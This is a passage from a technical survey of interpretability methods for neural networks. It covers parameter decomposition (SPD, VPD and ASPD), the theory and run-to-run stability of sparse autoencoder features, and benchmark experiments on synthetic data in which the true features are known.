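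Turning the unimportant subcomponents off completely would allow a decomposition that is just a lookup table. It could have a separate component for every training text, each built to reproduce the network's output on that text alone, plus a leftover component that makes the total equal the original weights. With only the right component on, every output would be perfect. The random numbers rule out this decomposition because they turn other components partly on, which would ruin its outputs.

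Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 subcomponents on the toy model. Five matched the columns of W almost perfectly in direction and length, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The team then added a matrix to the middle of the network. This matrix passes its two-dimensional input through unchanged. A transcoder could divide this step among more and more specialised latents. SPD used two subcomponents, the minimum for a two-dimensional matrix, while APD failed on this network.

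Another toy network uses 50 neurons to calculate x + ReLU(x) for 100 separate inputs. APD and SPD both split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one per input. For the weights leading out, APD found about 100 parts, while SPD found 50 that act together as a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's result to a poor choice for the number of active components, but even for this toy network, they had not known beforehand which decomposition was right.

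*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended SPD to a transformer trained on a toy copying task and to facts in GPT-2, using sentences such as "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball". The paper also describes how, with so little data, training the decomposition can write new computation into components that the data leaves unused, so the result no longer explains the original model.

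### Adding an adversary

Random removal rarely hits on the worst combination. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that, without further safeguards, some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents could make a model's predictions worse than random. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds an optimiser that adjusts the values of r to do as much damage as possible. The decomposition has to learn to withstand it. The full objective has five terms:

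| Term | What it penalises | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Weight difference | The gap between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents | Computation hidden in the remainder |
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the output under random removal | Lookup tables, and training that stalls early or attends only to the worst cases |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging removal the optimiser finds | Failures that random removal seldom reveals |
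| Importance | High values of g | Marking every subcomponent as necessary on every input |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that are important on many inputs | Combining unrelated mechanisms in one subcomponent |

The last term is necessary because two mechanisms that never operate together can sometimes share one rank-one matrix without raising the importance penalty. The frequency penalty for a subcomponent that is fully important at s positions is proportional to s × log₂(1 + s). This quantity is 25.4 for one subcomponent that is important at eight positions, but totals 18.6 for two that are important at four positions each, so training favours splitting the mechanisms.

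Even good decompositions would fail against an adversary with unlimited freedom. When mechanisms are in superposition, each inactive one adds a little interference, which mostly cancels out. If an adversary removed only the negative contributions, the rest could add up and change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same removals for a whole batch of texts when they evaluate a decomposition. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

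### What VPD found in a language model

The team trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Only about 10,000 of these remained in use after training, and each token needed an average of 205.

With all subcomponents on, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. The loss was 2.84 under random removal and 2.94 with only the important subcomponents on. A loss of 2.94 means about 20% less probability for the correct next token than the original gives, and the original had reached that loss after 12% of its training. The adversary did far more damage, raising the KL divergence between the two models' predictions to 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps and 40 after 320. So some of the subcomponents that VPD marks as unimportant still matter in certain combinations.

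VPD treats attention weights and MLP weights the same way, unlike most activation methods. In the second layer, one subcomponent of the query weights and one of the key weights make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced this attention in all of those heads. Because the mechanism spans several heads, studying one head at a time would have revealed only part of it.

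Bushnaq and colleagues also traced a few predictions through the model with attribution graphs. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They kept only the subcomponents needed for this prediction, which left 150 with two main routes through them. One route carries gender information from "princess" to the next position through the last attention layer. The other responds to the verb "lost" and raises the score of pronouns. Removing the subcomponent at the end of the first route from the full model changed the top prediction to "his".

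They could also reproduce the prediction with just six subcomponents, which gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. But when the adversary could turn the other subcomponents on and off, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six leave out the weights that suppress competing words. Even with the 150, the adversary lowered the probability to 0.443. The researchers traced only the strongest routes among those 150.

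In another example, the model has to close an angle bracket after "< u , v". Removing two MLP subcomponents lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046, and the model predicted other closing symbols instead. This suggests that the two subcomponents identify the kind of bracket but aren't needed to detect that something needs closing.

Researchers can also edit a subcomponent directly, because it is part of the weights. The team changed the write direction of one that is active at the start of emoticons to favour the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but a conventional fine-tuning method trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects. The team had also picked a task for which the model had unusually specialised subcomponents.

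### VPD and transcoders on the same model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLP blocks with them at once. VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active parts, under all three ways of counting those parts. The comparison gives VPD an advantage because VPD is trained to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's output.

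The best transcoders trained on the final output did better than VPD under the conditions they were trained for, but much worse under others. In one group, each transcoder received the original model's activations during training. With 16 active latents per layer, these transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. When each transcoder instead received activations already altered by the ones before it, the group raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in both cases. Evidently, the transcoders had learned to compensate for particular errors as well as to imitate the MLP blocks.

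To compare how easy the parts are to interpret, the team showed a language model several inputs that activate a part and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick out the one that doesn't. VPD did about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, but only when the team ignored causal importances below 0.1. They consider this fair because removing those subcomponents barely changes the loss.

Larger transcoder dictionaries tend to split general latents into narrower ones. VPD seems to avoid this. It used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents when given anywhere from half to four times the original number. This count is stricter than the one that gave 10,000. The team also reports that only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% of latents in a similar test of transcoders. This is weaker evidence, because VPD subcomponents often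 have no match in another run. A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between write directions, and the average best similarity between VPD runs that differed only in their random starting point was 0.48, compared with 0.81 for single-layer transcoders trained in the usual way.

### Cost, tuning and larger models

VPD takes a lot of computation even for a small model. Judging by its dimensions, the network that estimates causal importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Researchers also have to tune several settings for each new model, especially the strength of the importance penalty and the learning rates of the decomposition and the adversary. If the penalty is too strong, the reconstruction collapses, and if it is too weak, too many subcomponents stay active.

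The names of the subcomponents also need checking. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote each name from up to 30 examples, and it missed that two query subcomponents mainly respond to a position near the start of the text. One subcomponent on the route from "princess" to "her" is active for female names but also in scientific writing, so it appears to be polysemantic. The team's method for grouping subcomponents into larger mechanisms compares activity only at the same token position, although attention mechanisms often involve two positions.

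An outside test casts doubt on how well VPD works in larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one weight matrix in each of three models and compared it with their own method, ASPD. In ASPD, each weight component turns on and off together with one latent in a dictionary for the residual stream. The active components are trained to reproduce the weight matrix's output, without using the model's final prediction.

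| Model | VPD, intruder test | ASPD, intruder test | VPD, targeted edits | ASPD, targeted edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 6.7 |

Guessing would score 0.20 on the intruder test. VPD was close to that for both larger models, and ignoring small causal importances, as its developers recommend, didn't help. For the edits, Cao and colleagues removed the components with the most influence on one latent of a separate SAE and measured how closely the effect was confined to that latent. A score of 1 here is no better than removing random components.

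Since VPD depends so much on tuning, its developers might have got better results on these models. The tests also don't measure whether the output survives adversarial removal of components, which is VPD's main aim. ASPD doesn't require this, and it doesn't require its components to add up to the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues had already pointed out that some of the variation inside the model is interference that doesn't affect the output, which is a reason not to aim for exact reconstruction there. But without these requirements, parameter decomposition is much less different from transcoders. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their framework, and on Qwen-3-8B a transcoder scored 0.60 on the intruder test, about the same as ASPD.

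## Theory and repeated training runs: is there one correct set of features?

VPD and transcoders can both reproduce a network's outputs fairly well while splitting it into different parts. A network may not have one correct set of features for such methods to find. Researchers have proved that, under certain conditions, the SAE dictionary that gives the lowest error with the fewest active latents must be the network's own, but language models probably don't meet those conditions.

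### Conditions for recovery

The result most favourable to a single correct set of features comes from older work on dictionary learning, which *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) applies to SAEs. Suppose every activation is a sum of at most k directions from a dictionary, and no two different codes with at most k active latents give the same activation. A dictionary with directions for "blue", "square" and their sum breaks the second condition for k = 2, because the first two directions together give the same activation as the third alone. If two dictionaries meet both conditions and exactly reconstruct a varied enough set of activations, they are identical apart from the order and scale of their directions.

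Real SAEs never reconstruct activations exactly, and the theorem's requirement that the codes be "varied enough" is hard to meet. For 16 latents with 3 active, the proof uses 940,800 different codes. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, the same formula gives a number with more than 360 digits. Fewer codes may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, instead assume that features are independent and that each is absent with the same probability. Their simplified SAE has no offsets or sparsity penalty, uses the same weights in the encoder and decoder, and has at least as many latents as there are features. They prove that as the probability of absence approaches 1, the true directions minimise the error and the latent values equal the true strengths. If the numbers of latents and features are equal,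 no other solution is as good. Recovery works in this limit because almost no input contains two features, so there is no interference.

When several features are present, an SAE can have the right directions and still give the wrong values, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, three features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the second and third point in opposite directions and partly cancel. The latent values are therefore 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and the strongest feature no longer has the highest value.

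The recovery theorem also requires that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. A space of n dimensions can hold at most 2n such directions, while superposition is supposed to allow many more. The pentagon, with five features in two dimensions, already exceeds the limit of four.

Which dictionary has the lowest error also depends on how the activations are scaled. Stretching one direction by a factor of 100 makes an error along it count 10,000 times as much. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) rescaled artificial activations without losing information. The learned directions matched the true ones best, with an average similarity of 0.84, when training used the same scaling in which they had generated the features. With the wrong scaling, the similarity could fall to about 0.5, and nobody knows the right scaling for a language model.

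### The limits of a one-step encoder

An SAE calculates its latent values in one pass, while classical sparse coding searches for the best code for each activation separately, which takes much longer. The resulting difference in quality is called the amortisation gap, because the encoder amortises the search by spreading its computation over all inputs.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that this gap can't always be closed. The proof assumes N features in M dimensions, with up to K features present at once, where K is at least 2. M is smaller than N but large enough for an ideal search to recover every code. Under these conditions, an encoder made of one matrix and a simple non-linear function must get some codes wrong. Its N readings are all calculated from the same M numbers, so before the non-linear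 step they can vary in only M independent ways. The correct codes vary in N independent ways, and applying ReLU to each reading separately can't make up the difference. This is compatible with Cui and colleagues' result, which concerns inputs that almost never contain two features.

The gap seems to matter in practice. O'Neill and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE on GPT-2 and another whose encoder had an extra hidden layer. The second SAE had slightly lower error (0.055 versus 0.061) with fewer active latents (31 versus 36). Descriptions of its latents also predicted their activity better, with a median score of 0.83 compared with about 0.6.

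Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder to avoid finding features that the network can't access. O'Neill and colleagues reply that this is too restrictive, since many layers of computation produced the activations. But explaining an output depends on what later layers can read, and an MLP neuron, like a simple encoder, reads the residual stream with one set of weights and a simple non-linear function. A better encoder could identify a feature exactly even though the next layer's neurons receive it with interference.

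### Absorption

Even without superposition, and with a perfect encoder, the objective can favour the wrong features. In the simplest case, two features always appear together, and reconstruction alone can't reliably separate them, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. In a more common case, a specific feature always appears with a general one. For example, the word "short" always starts with S.

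Suppose 80 of 100 inputs have only a general feature and the other 20 also have a more specific one. A code without absorption has one latent for each feature, while a code with absorption has one latent for the general feature when it appears alone and another whose direction is the sum of the two features' directions.

| Inputs | Active latents, honest code | Active latents, absorbing code |
|---|---|---|
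| 80 with only the general feature | General | General |
| 20 with both features | General and specific | Combined |
| Total activations | 80 + 40 = 120 | 80 + 20 = 100 |

Both codes rebuild every activation exactly, so the absorbing code has the lower training loss because it is sparser. Its "general" latent is inactive on 20 inputs that have the general feature. The absorbing code also has the lower loss under an L1 penalty. If the two features have strength 1 and directions at right angles, the combined latent needs a value of about 1.41, so the absorbing code's total is about 108, compared with 120 for the other code. The encoder can easily produce the absorbing code. If the general latent's encoder direction is the general direction minus the specific one, the latent's value is 1 when the general feature is alone and 0 when both are present.

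Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, confirmed this with four artificial features at right angles to each other in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered them all perfectly. When one feature appeared only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbing code for that pair and still recovered the other two. A lack of room did not cause the absorption, since there were far more dimensions than features.

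They then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B by prompting the model for the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on labelled examples and found the SAE latent that best matched it. In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction aligned with the probe only about a fifth as well as latent 6510's, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the probe's "starts with S" direction to the residual stream.

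Setting latent 1085 to zero affected the model's answer far more than zeroing any other latent. Removing the probe's direction from latent 1085 eliminated this effect. So the model was using the first-letter information, which the SAE had encoded in the latent for "short".

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases in which the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates. Because of absorption, an inactive latent is weak evidence that a property is absent, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to use a latent to detect bias or deception.

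Later designs are meant to make absorption less likely. Matryoshka training is one, though it only partly solves the problem, and Lamsiyah and colleagues list others that use gates to link specific latents to more general ones. Extra training data doesn't reliably help. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million.

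### Splitting, hedging and the wrong L0

Splitting is a milder problem than absorption. A larger dictionary may replace one general latent with several specific ones, such as "algebra" and "geometry" instead of "mathematics". In one of the Gemma SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with "l" and another for words starting with "L". Together, the two identify words starting with either letter form much better than one does alone. Splitting does little harm if researchers notice that the latents belong together. Absorption is harder to detect because the missing cases can be scattered over many latents for individual words.

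Hedging happens when an SAE has too few latents. Take the same 100 inputs, but suppose the SAE has only one latent and no offsets. If the latent's direction is exactly the general feature, the total squared error is 20, because the SAE misses the specific feature on 20 inputs. Mixing in the specific feature at about a quarter of the strength of the general one lowers the error to 15.3, but the latent then adds some of the specific feature to the 80 inputs that don't have it. Hedging comes from the pressure to reduce error, whereas absorption comes from the pressure to activate few latents on each input. Reducing one problem can worsen the other. For example, the smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE is narrow by design, which discourages absorption but may encourage hedging.

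Choosing the wrong L0 can also distort the features. If the SAE can use only one latent per input, it can't represent the two features separately on the 20 inputs that contain both, and only a combined latent can reconstruct those inputs exactly. If it can use too many, it can lower the error by adding up latents that mix features, so there is less pressure for each latent to match one feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of 128 known features with K = 20 but only 23.4% with K = 50.

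No one knows the right L0 for a language model, and it may differ between features. In the first-letter experiment, latents in SAEs with a low L0 gave few false alarms but missed many words, while those in SAEs with a high L0 had the opposite problem. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, and it also varied between letters.

### Training the same dictionary twice

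If training led to one correct dictionary, two runs that differ only in their random starting weights should find the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training two TopK SAEs, each with about 32,000 latents, on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

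The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. In each of nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and higher values of K lowered the overlap, while longer training and the older L1 penalty raised it.

Some of the latents that appeared in only one run were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A single run can therefore lack meaningful features that appear in another, and a latent can have a good description without reappearing in other runs.

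Song and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that good design can make dictionaries reproducible. They report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. But this figure is the average similarity of the best-matching pairs, not the share of latents that recur. If every pair had a similarity of 0.69, consistency would be 0.69, but no latent would count as recurring at a threshold of 0.7.

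Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared across runs. The average was about 75%. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. That 75% is hard to compare with Paulo and Belrose's figures because the models and dictionaries differ and this study matched latents only by their decoder directions.

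The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity. Many of the unstable latents responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

Some of the disagreement between runs may come from too little training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million activations. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching latents rose from 2% with 5 million activations to 29% with 50 million, although the reconstructions were already nearly as good with 5 million. The paper also proves that the dictionaries will eventually agree as the data grows, but the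 proof assumes that all the best solutions contain the same features.

Agreement between runs would not prove that the features are correct, although a latent that appears in only one run is suspect. The training objective could produce the same artifacts every time. For example, absorption lowers the training loss, so independent runs may well learn the same absorbing latents.

### Features that are not single directions

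The unstable latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' study differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space. This would make sense if some features need more than one direction. *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025) reports that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on circles, and that these circles affect the models' behaviour. A position on a circle takes two numbers, and neither has a clear meaning without the other.

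An SAE can rebuild such a circle in many ways. Suppose the points are spread evenly around it, as they might be for the time of day. Three latents with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can represent every point with at most two active at once, and so can three latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both dictionaries have the same average error and sparsity, so the random starting weights determine which one training finds. An SAE could also use a dozen latents, each covering a short arc. Researchers might then describe these as a dozen separate features and miss the circle.

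Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data whose true features lay in a low-dimensional subspace. Repeated runs found the subspace but not the individual features. The same problem arises for manifolds, which are more general shapes such as curved lines or surfaces. For these features, the group of latents is a better unit of explanation than any single latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues list methods that look for subspaces or manifolds directly, but researchers who use them have to decide which shapes to allow.

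### Larger and smaller dictionaries

A correct set of features should be complete, and no feature in it should be a combination of simpler ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested both properties by comparing SAEs of different sizes, mostly on GPT-2.

One test of completeness adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the new latent contains information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768 latents, and adding them to the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error. One of these 657 latents responds to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it is active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other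 inputs, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher.

A larger dictionary is more complete, but it also tends to contain more latents that represent combinations of features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", need only one active. Training for sparsity therefore favours the nine, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

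Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first one's 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. Many of the parts also resembled latents in a small ordinary SAE. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may contain something that these parts leave out.

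Making the dictionary larger also doesn't eliminate every reconstruction error. Engels found that the tokens SAEs reconstruct poorly are largely the same at different dictionary sizes and sparsities. He suspects that SAEs systematically miss features that are active on many inputs.

Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the true features.

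### Features that do not add up to the activation

The Einstein latent also raises the possibility that a network uses both the whole and its parts. Researchers usually assume that a feature has a single value and that later layers can read it along a direction. An SAE needs a third assumption, that the activation is the sum of all the features, each multiplied by its value. This doesn't follow from the first two.

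Suppose a network describes animals by two attributes, size and furriness, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and represents a bear as the combination (0.6, 0.8). Some later neurons read the size direction, perhaps to compute whether an animal fits through a door. Others read along (0.6, 0.8) to retrieve facts about bears. For a bear, the readings are 0.6 for size, 0.8 for furriness and 1 for bear, and the network uses all three. But adding up the three directions, each multiplied by its reading, gives (1.2, 1.6), twice the actual activation.

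A dictionary can avoid counting the same thing twice by leaving out either the latent for bears or the latents for their attributes. With 50 attributes and 1,000 animals, a dictionary of attributes would turn one lookup of a fact about bears into as many as 50 connections. A dictionary of animals would connect a neuron that reads size to hundreds of animals. Including both and halving the values would give the correct sum, but the latents would no longer have the values that the neurons read.

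One objection is that if a bear is just its attributes, the attributes are the real features and "bear" is only a name for a common combination of them. On this view, a real bear feature would need its own direction, so that the network could represent a tiny, hairless bear and still recognise it as a bear. The reply is that some of the network's weights respond specifically to the usual combination of bear attributes, and a list of the separate attributes would not show this.

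The example is hypothetical and doesn't show how often language models work this way. If they often do, no dictionary of activations, however large or well trained, could list all their features with the right values. Parameter decomposition doesn't need the third assumption, because the directions its components read and write don't have to add up to the activation.

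## Experiments in which the true features are known

Researchers don't have a list of a language model's true features, so they can't count how many of them an SAE finds. They can do this with artificial activations, which they build from feature directions they choose themselves. They add up a few of these directions to make each activation, then train an SAE on the activations without giving it the directions. For each true direction, they find the latent whose direction is closest. A feature counts as recovered if the cosine similarity between the two exceeds a threshold such as 0.8 or 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match.

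### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Early tests of this kind typically had about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas SAEs for language models often have at least 32 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features. Each activation was the sum of about 20 of them, at varying strengths. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data.

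In one version of the experiment, every feature appeared on 0.625% of inputs. In the more realistic version, the frequencies ranged from about 6% to one in 316,000.

| SAE type | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 features | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

Explained variance did not reflect these differences. With unequal frequencies, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, although TopK recovered around five times as many features as the others. With equal frequencies, the three types that found almost no features still explained about 67%.

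An SAE can reconstruct activations this well with the wrong directions because there are about 5 × 10⁵¹ ways to pick 20 directions out of 3,200. In a space of only 100 dimensions, many of these combinations come close to any given activation.

TopK's near-perfect score shows that the equal-frequency data contained enough information to recover the features. Its success is a little surprising, because the true number of features varied from input to input, which BatchTopK allows for and TopK doesn't. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit of 20 latents per input leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they don't expect the advantage to carry over to language models. On Gemma-2-2B, partly randomised versions of a TopK SAE remained competitive with the fully trained one, as did those of other SAE types.

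### Why rare features are lost

Training minimises the average error over all inputs, so a feature matters in proportion to how often it appears. In the unequal version of the experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the rarer half account for less than 1%. An SAE could miss that entire half with almost no increase in its average error. Nearly all the features that the SAEs recovered were among the most common. Matryoshka recovered slightly more of the moderately common features, but missed some of the most common ones.

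How often a latent is active also affects what it can learn. Suppose a feature appears on one input in 100,000 and a latent is active on 1% of inputs. Even if the latent never misses the feature, 99.9% of the inputs that shape its direction don't contain it. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, controlled how often latents were active and found that they learned features reliably only within a certain range. If a feature's frequency is f, a latent's frequency is p and there are d dimensions, their theory gives the range, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, as

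f ≤ p ≤ the smaller of √f and d × f

In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a latent for a feature that appears on one input in 100,000 would have to be active on no more than about 0.3% of inputs. TopK and the L1 penalty limit how many latents are active on an input, but they don't directly control how often each one is active.

Chen and colleagues' method, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the latents into groups with different target frequencies, such as 10%, 5% and 2.5%. During training, it lowers a latent's offset if the latent is active more often than its target and raises the offset if the latent is almost never active. In a test with common and rare features, using several groups recovered more features than using a single target when the rare features were less than about 0.3 times as frequent as the common ones.

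The team also proves that a simplified version with one group recovers every feature, assuming that the features' directions are random and that all features are equally common. But the number of latents that the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of features per input. If each latent is active on 1% of inputs, every additional feature per input multiplies that number by at least 100.

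### The wrong number of active latents

Chen and colleagues also ran the experiment, cited earlier, in which TopK recovered far fewer features when K was too high. They used 128 features in 42 dimensions and an SAE with 8,192 latents, or 64 per feature. Half the inputs contained 3 features and the other half contained 20, so each feature appeared in about 9% of inputs.

| Method | Recovered, similarity at least 0.9 | Recovered, similarity at least 0.8 |
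|---|---|---|
| TopK, K = 20 | 98.4% | 100% |
| TopK, K = 30 | 24.2% | 98.4% |
| TopK, K = 50 | 23.4% | 94.5% |
| Group Bias Adaptation, targets from 0.1% to 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Group Bias Adaptation, targets from 0.1% to 1% | 3.9% | 38.3% |

The size of the fall depends heavily on the threshold. With K = 50, about 71% of the features had a similarity between 0.8 and 0.9 to their closest latent. At a similarity of 0.85, about 28% of the latent's squared length lies outside the true direction. So the SAE kept most of these features, but its latents for them also pointed partly in other directions. Someone who only read descriptions of the latents might not notice this, but using the latents to edit the network would also change other features.

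The last row shows that Group Bias Adaptation also depends on its settings. When every group's target was 1% or less, no group suited features that appear on 9% of inputs. But covering a wide range of frequencies is easier than guessing the right K, because it doesn't require knowing any feature's frequency in advance. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, all the features in this experiment were equally common, so it provides no evidence about rare ones.

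### Adding hierarchy and correlation

The features in the experiments described so far had no relationships such as "every golden retriever is a dog", which lead to absorption. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a larger artificial dataset that includes them. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present at once. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be present only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent never appear together. Some features also tend to occur together for other reasons, and features vary widely in frequency.

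The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that dictionaries for language models are also smaller than the true number of features. At least three quarters of the features therefore could not have a latent of their own. Instead of counting recovered features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mainly measured how well each latent detects the feature it matches best. Precision is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active. They combine the two as

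F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, which reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes on the same activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The comparison isn't exact, because the probes were trained with labels and the two averages may cover different features, but it shows that the activations contained enough information for a higher score. Allowing more active latents raised recall and lowered precision, as in the first-letter experiment on Gemma-2-2B.

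Better reconstruction again did not mean better features. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best but reconstructed the activations relatively poorly, and matching-pursuit SAEs did the opposite. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions. Feature directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions, and most SAEs then explained less of the variance. Matching-pursuit SAEs explained more, but matched the true features less well. Their step-by-step encoder was evidently using the accidental overlaps between directions to reduce reconstruction error. This complicates O'Neill and colleagues' case for more powerful encoders.

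Stronger correlations between features in the data raised explained variance but slightly lowered F1, probably because the SAEs merged features that often appeared together. When the strength of each feature varied more, the SAEs learned more accurate directions but became worse at detecting the features, since weak occurrences are hard to tell apart from interference.

### From artificial data to language models

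Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. Every activation in it is a sum of feature directions, as SAEs assume. An SAE design that fails there is therefore unlikely to succeed on a language model, where that assumption may be only partly true.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic experiment would only be harder, since their features were independent. Correlations probably would make it harder, but how badly an SAE fails also depends on how crowded the features are, and theirs were much more crowded than those of a language model may be. One measure of crowding is the average similarity between a feature's direction and that of its nearest neighbour. It is about 0.36 for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, as in their experiment. The same ratio of 32 features per dimension would give only about 0.09 in Gemma-2-2B, which has far more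 dimensions. In SynthSAEBench it is about 0.15, roughly what the benchmark's team estimates a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The figure of 7 to 9% therefore shouldn't be read as an estimate for real SAEs. The bias towards common features is more likely to carry over, because it comes from the training objective.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that the problem is the SAEs and their training, not the assumption about how networks represent features. Their results don't support ruling out the assumption as a problem, because the artificial data satisfy it by design. The results show that SAEs would have trouble even if the assumption were true of language models, but not whether it is true of them.

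Success on artificial data is weak evidence about language models, because the team had to guess the number of features, the depth of the hierarchy and the strength of the correlations. The benchmark does reproduce several patterns that researchers had already seen in language models, including the good detection and poor reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs. It is also useful for checking other measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses it to test whether standard benchmark scores reflect the true quality of an SAE.

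Group Bias Adaptation recovered features almost perfectly on artificial data, but this success transferred only partly to a language model. Chen and colleagues used the method to train an SAE on Gemma-2-2B and compared it with six public ones. It had the lowest absorption score, 0.004, compared with 0.016 for the next best, a Matryoshka SAE. But when they used the latents to classify texts, all seven SAEs were between 95.6% and 95.9% accurate.

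### Board games and a sentence about two people

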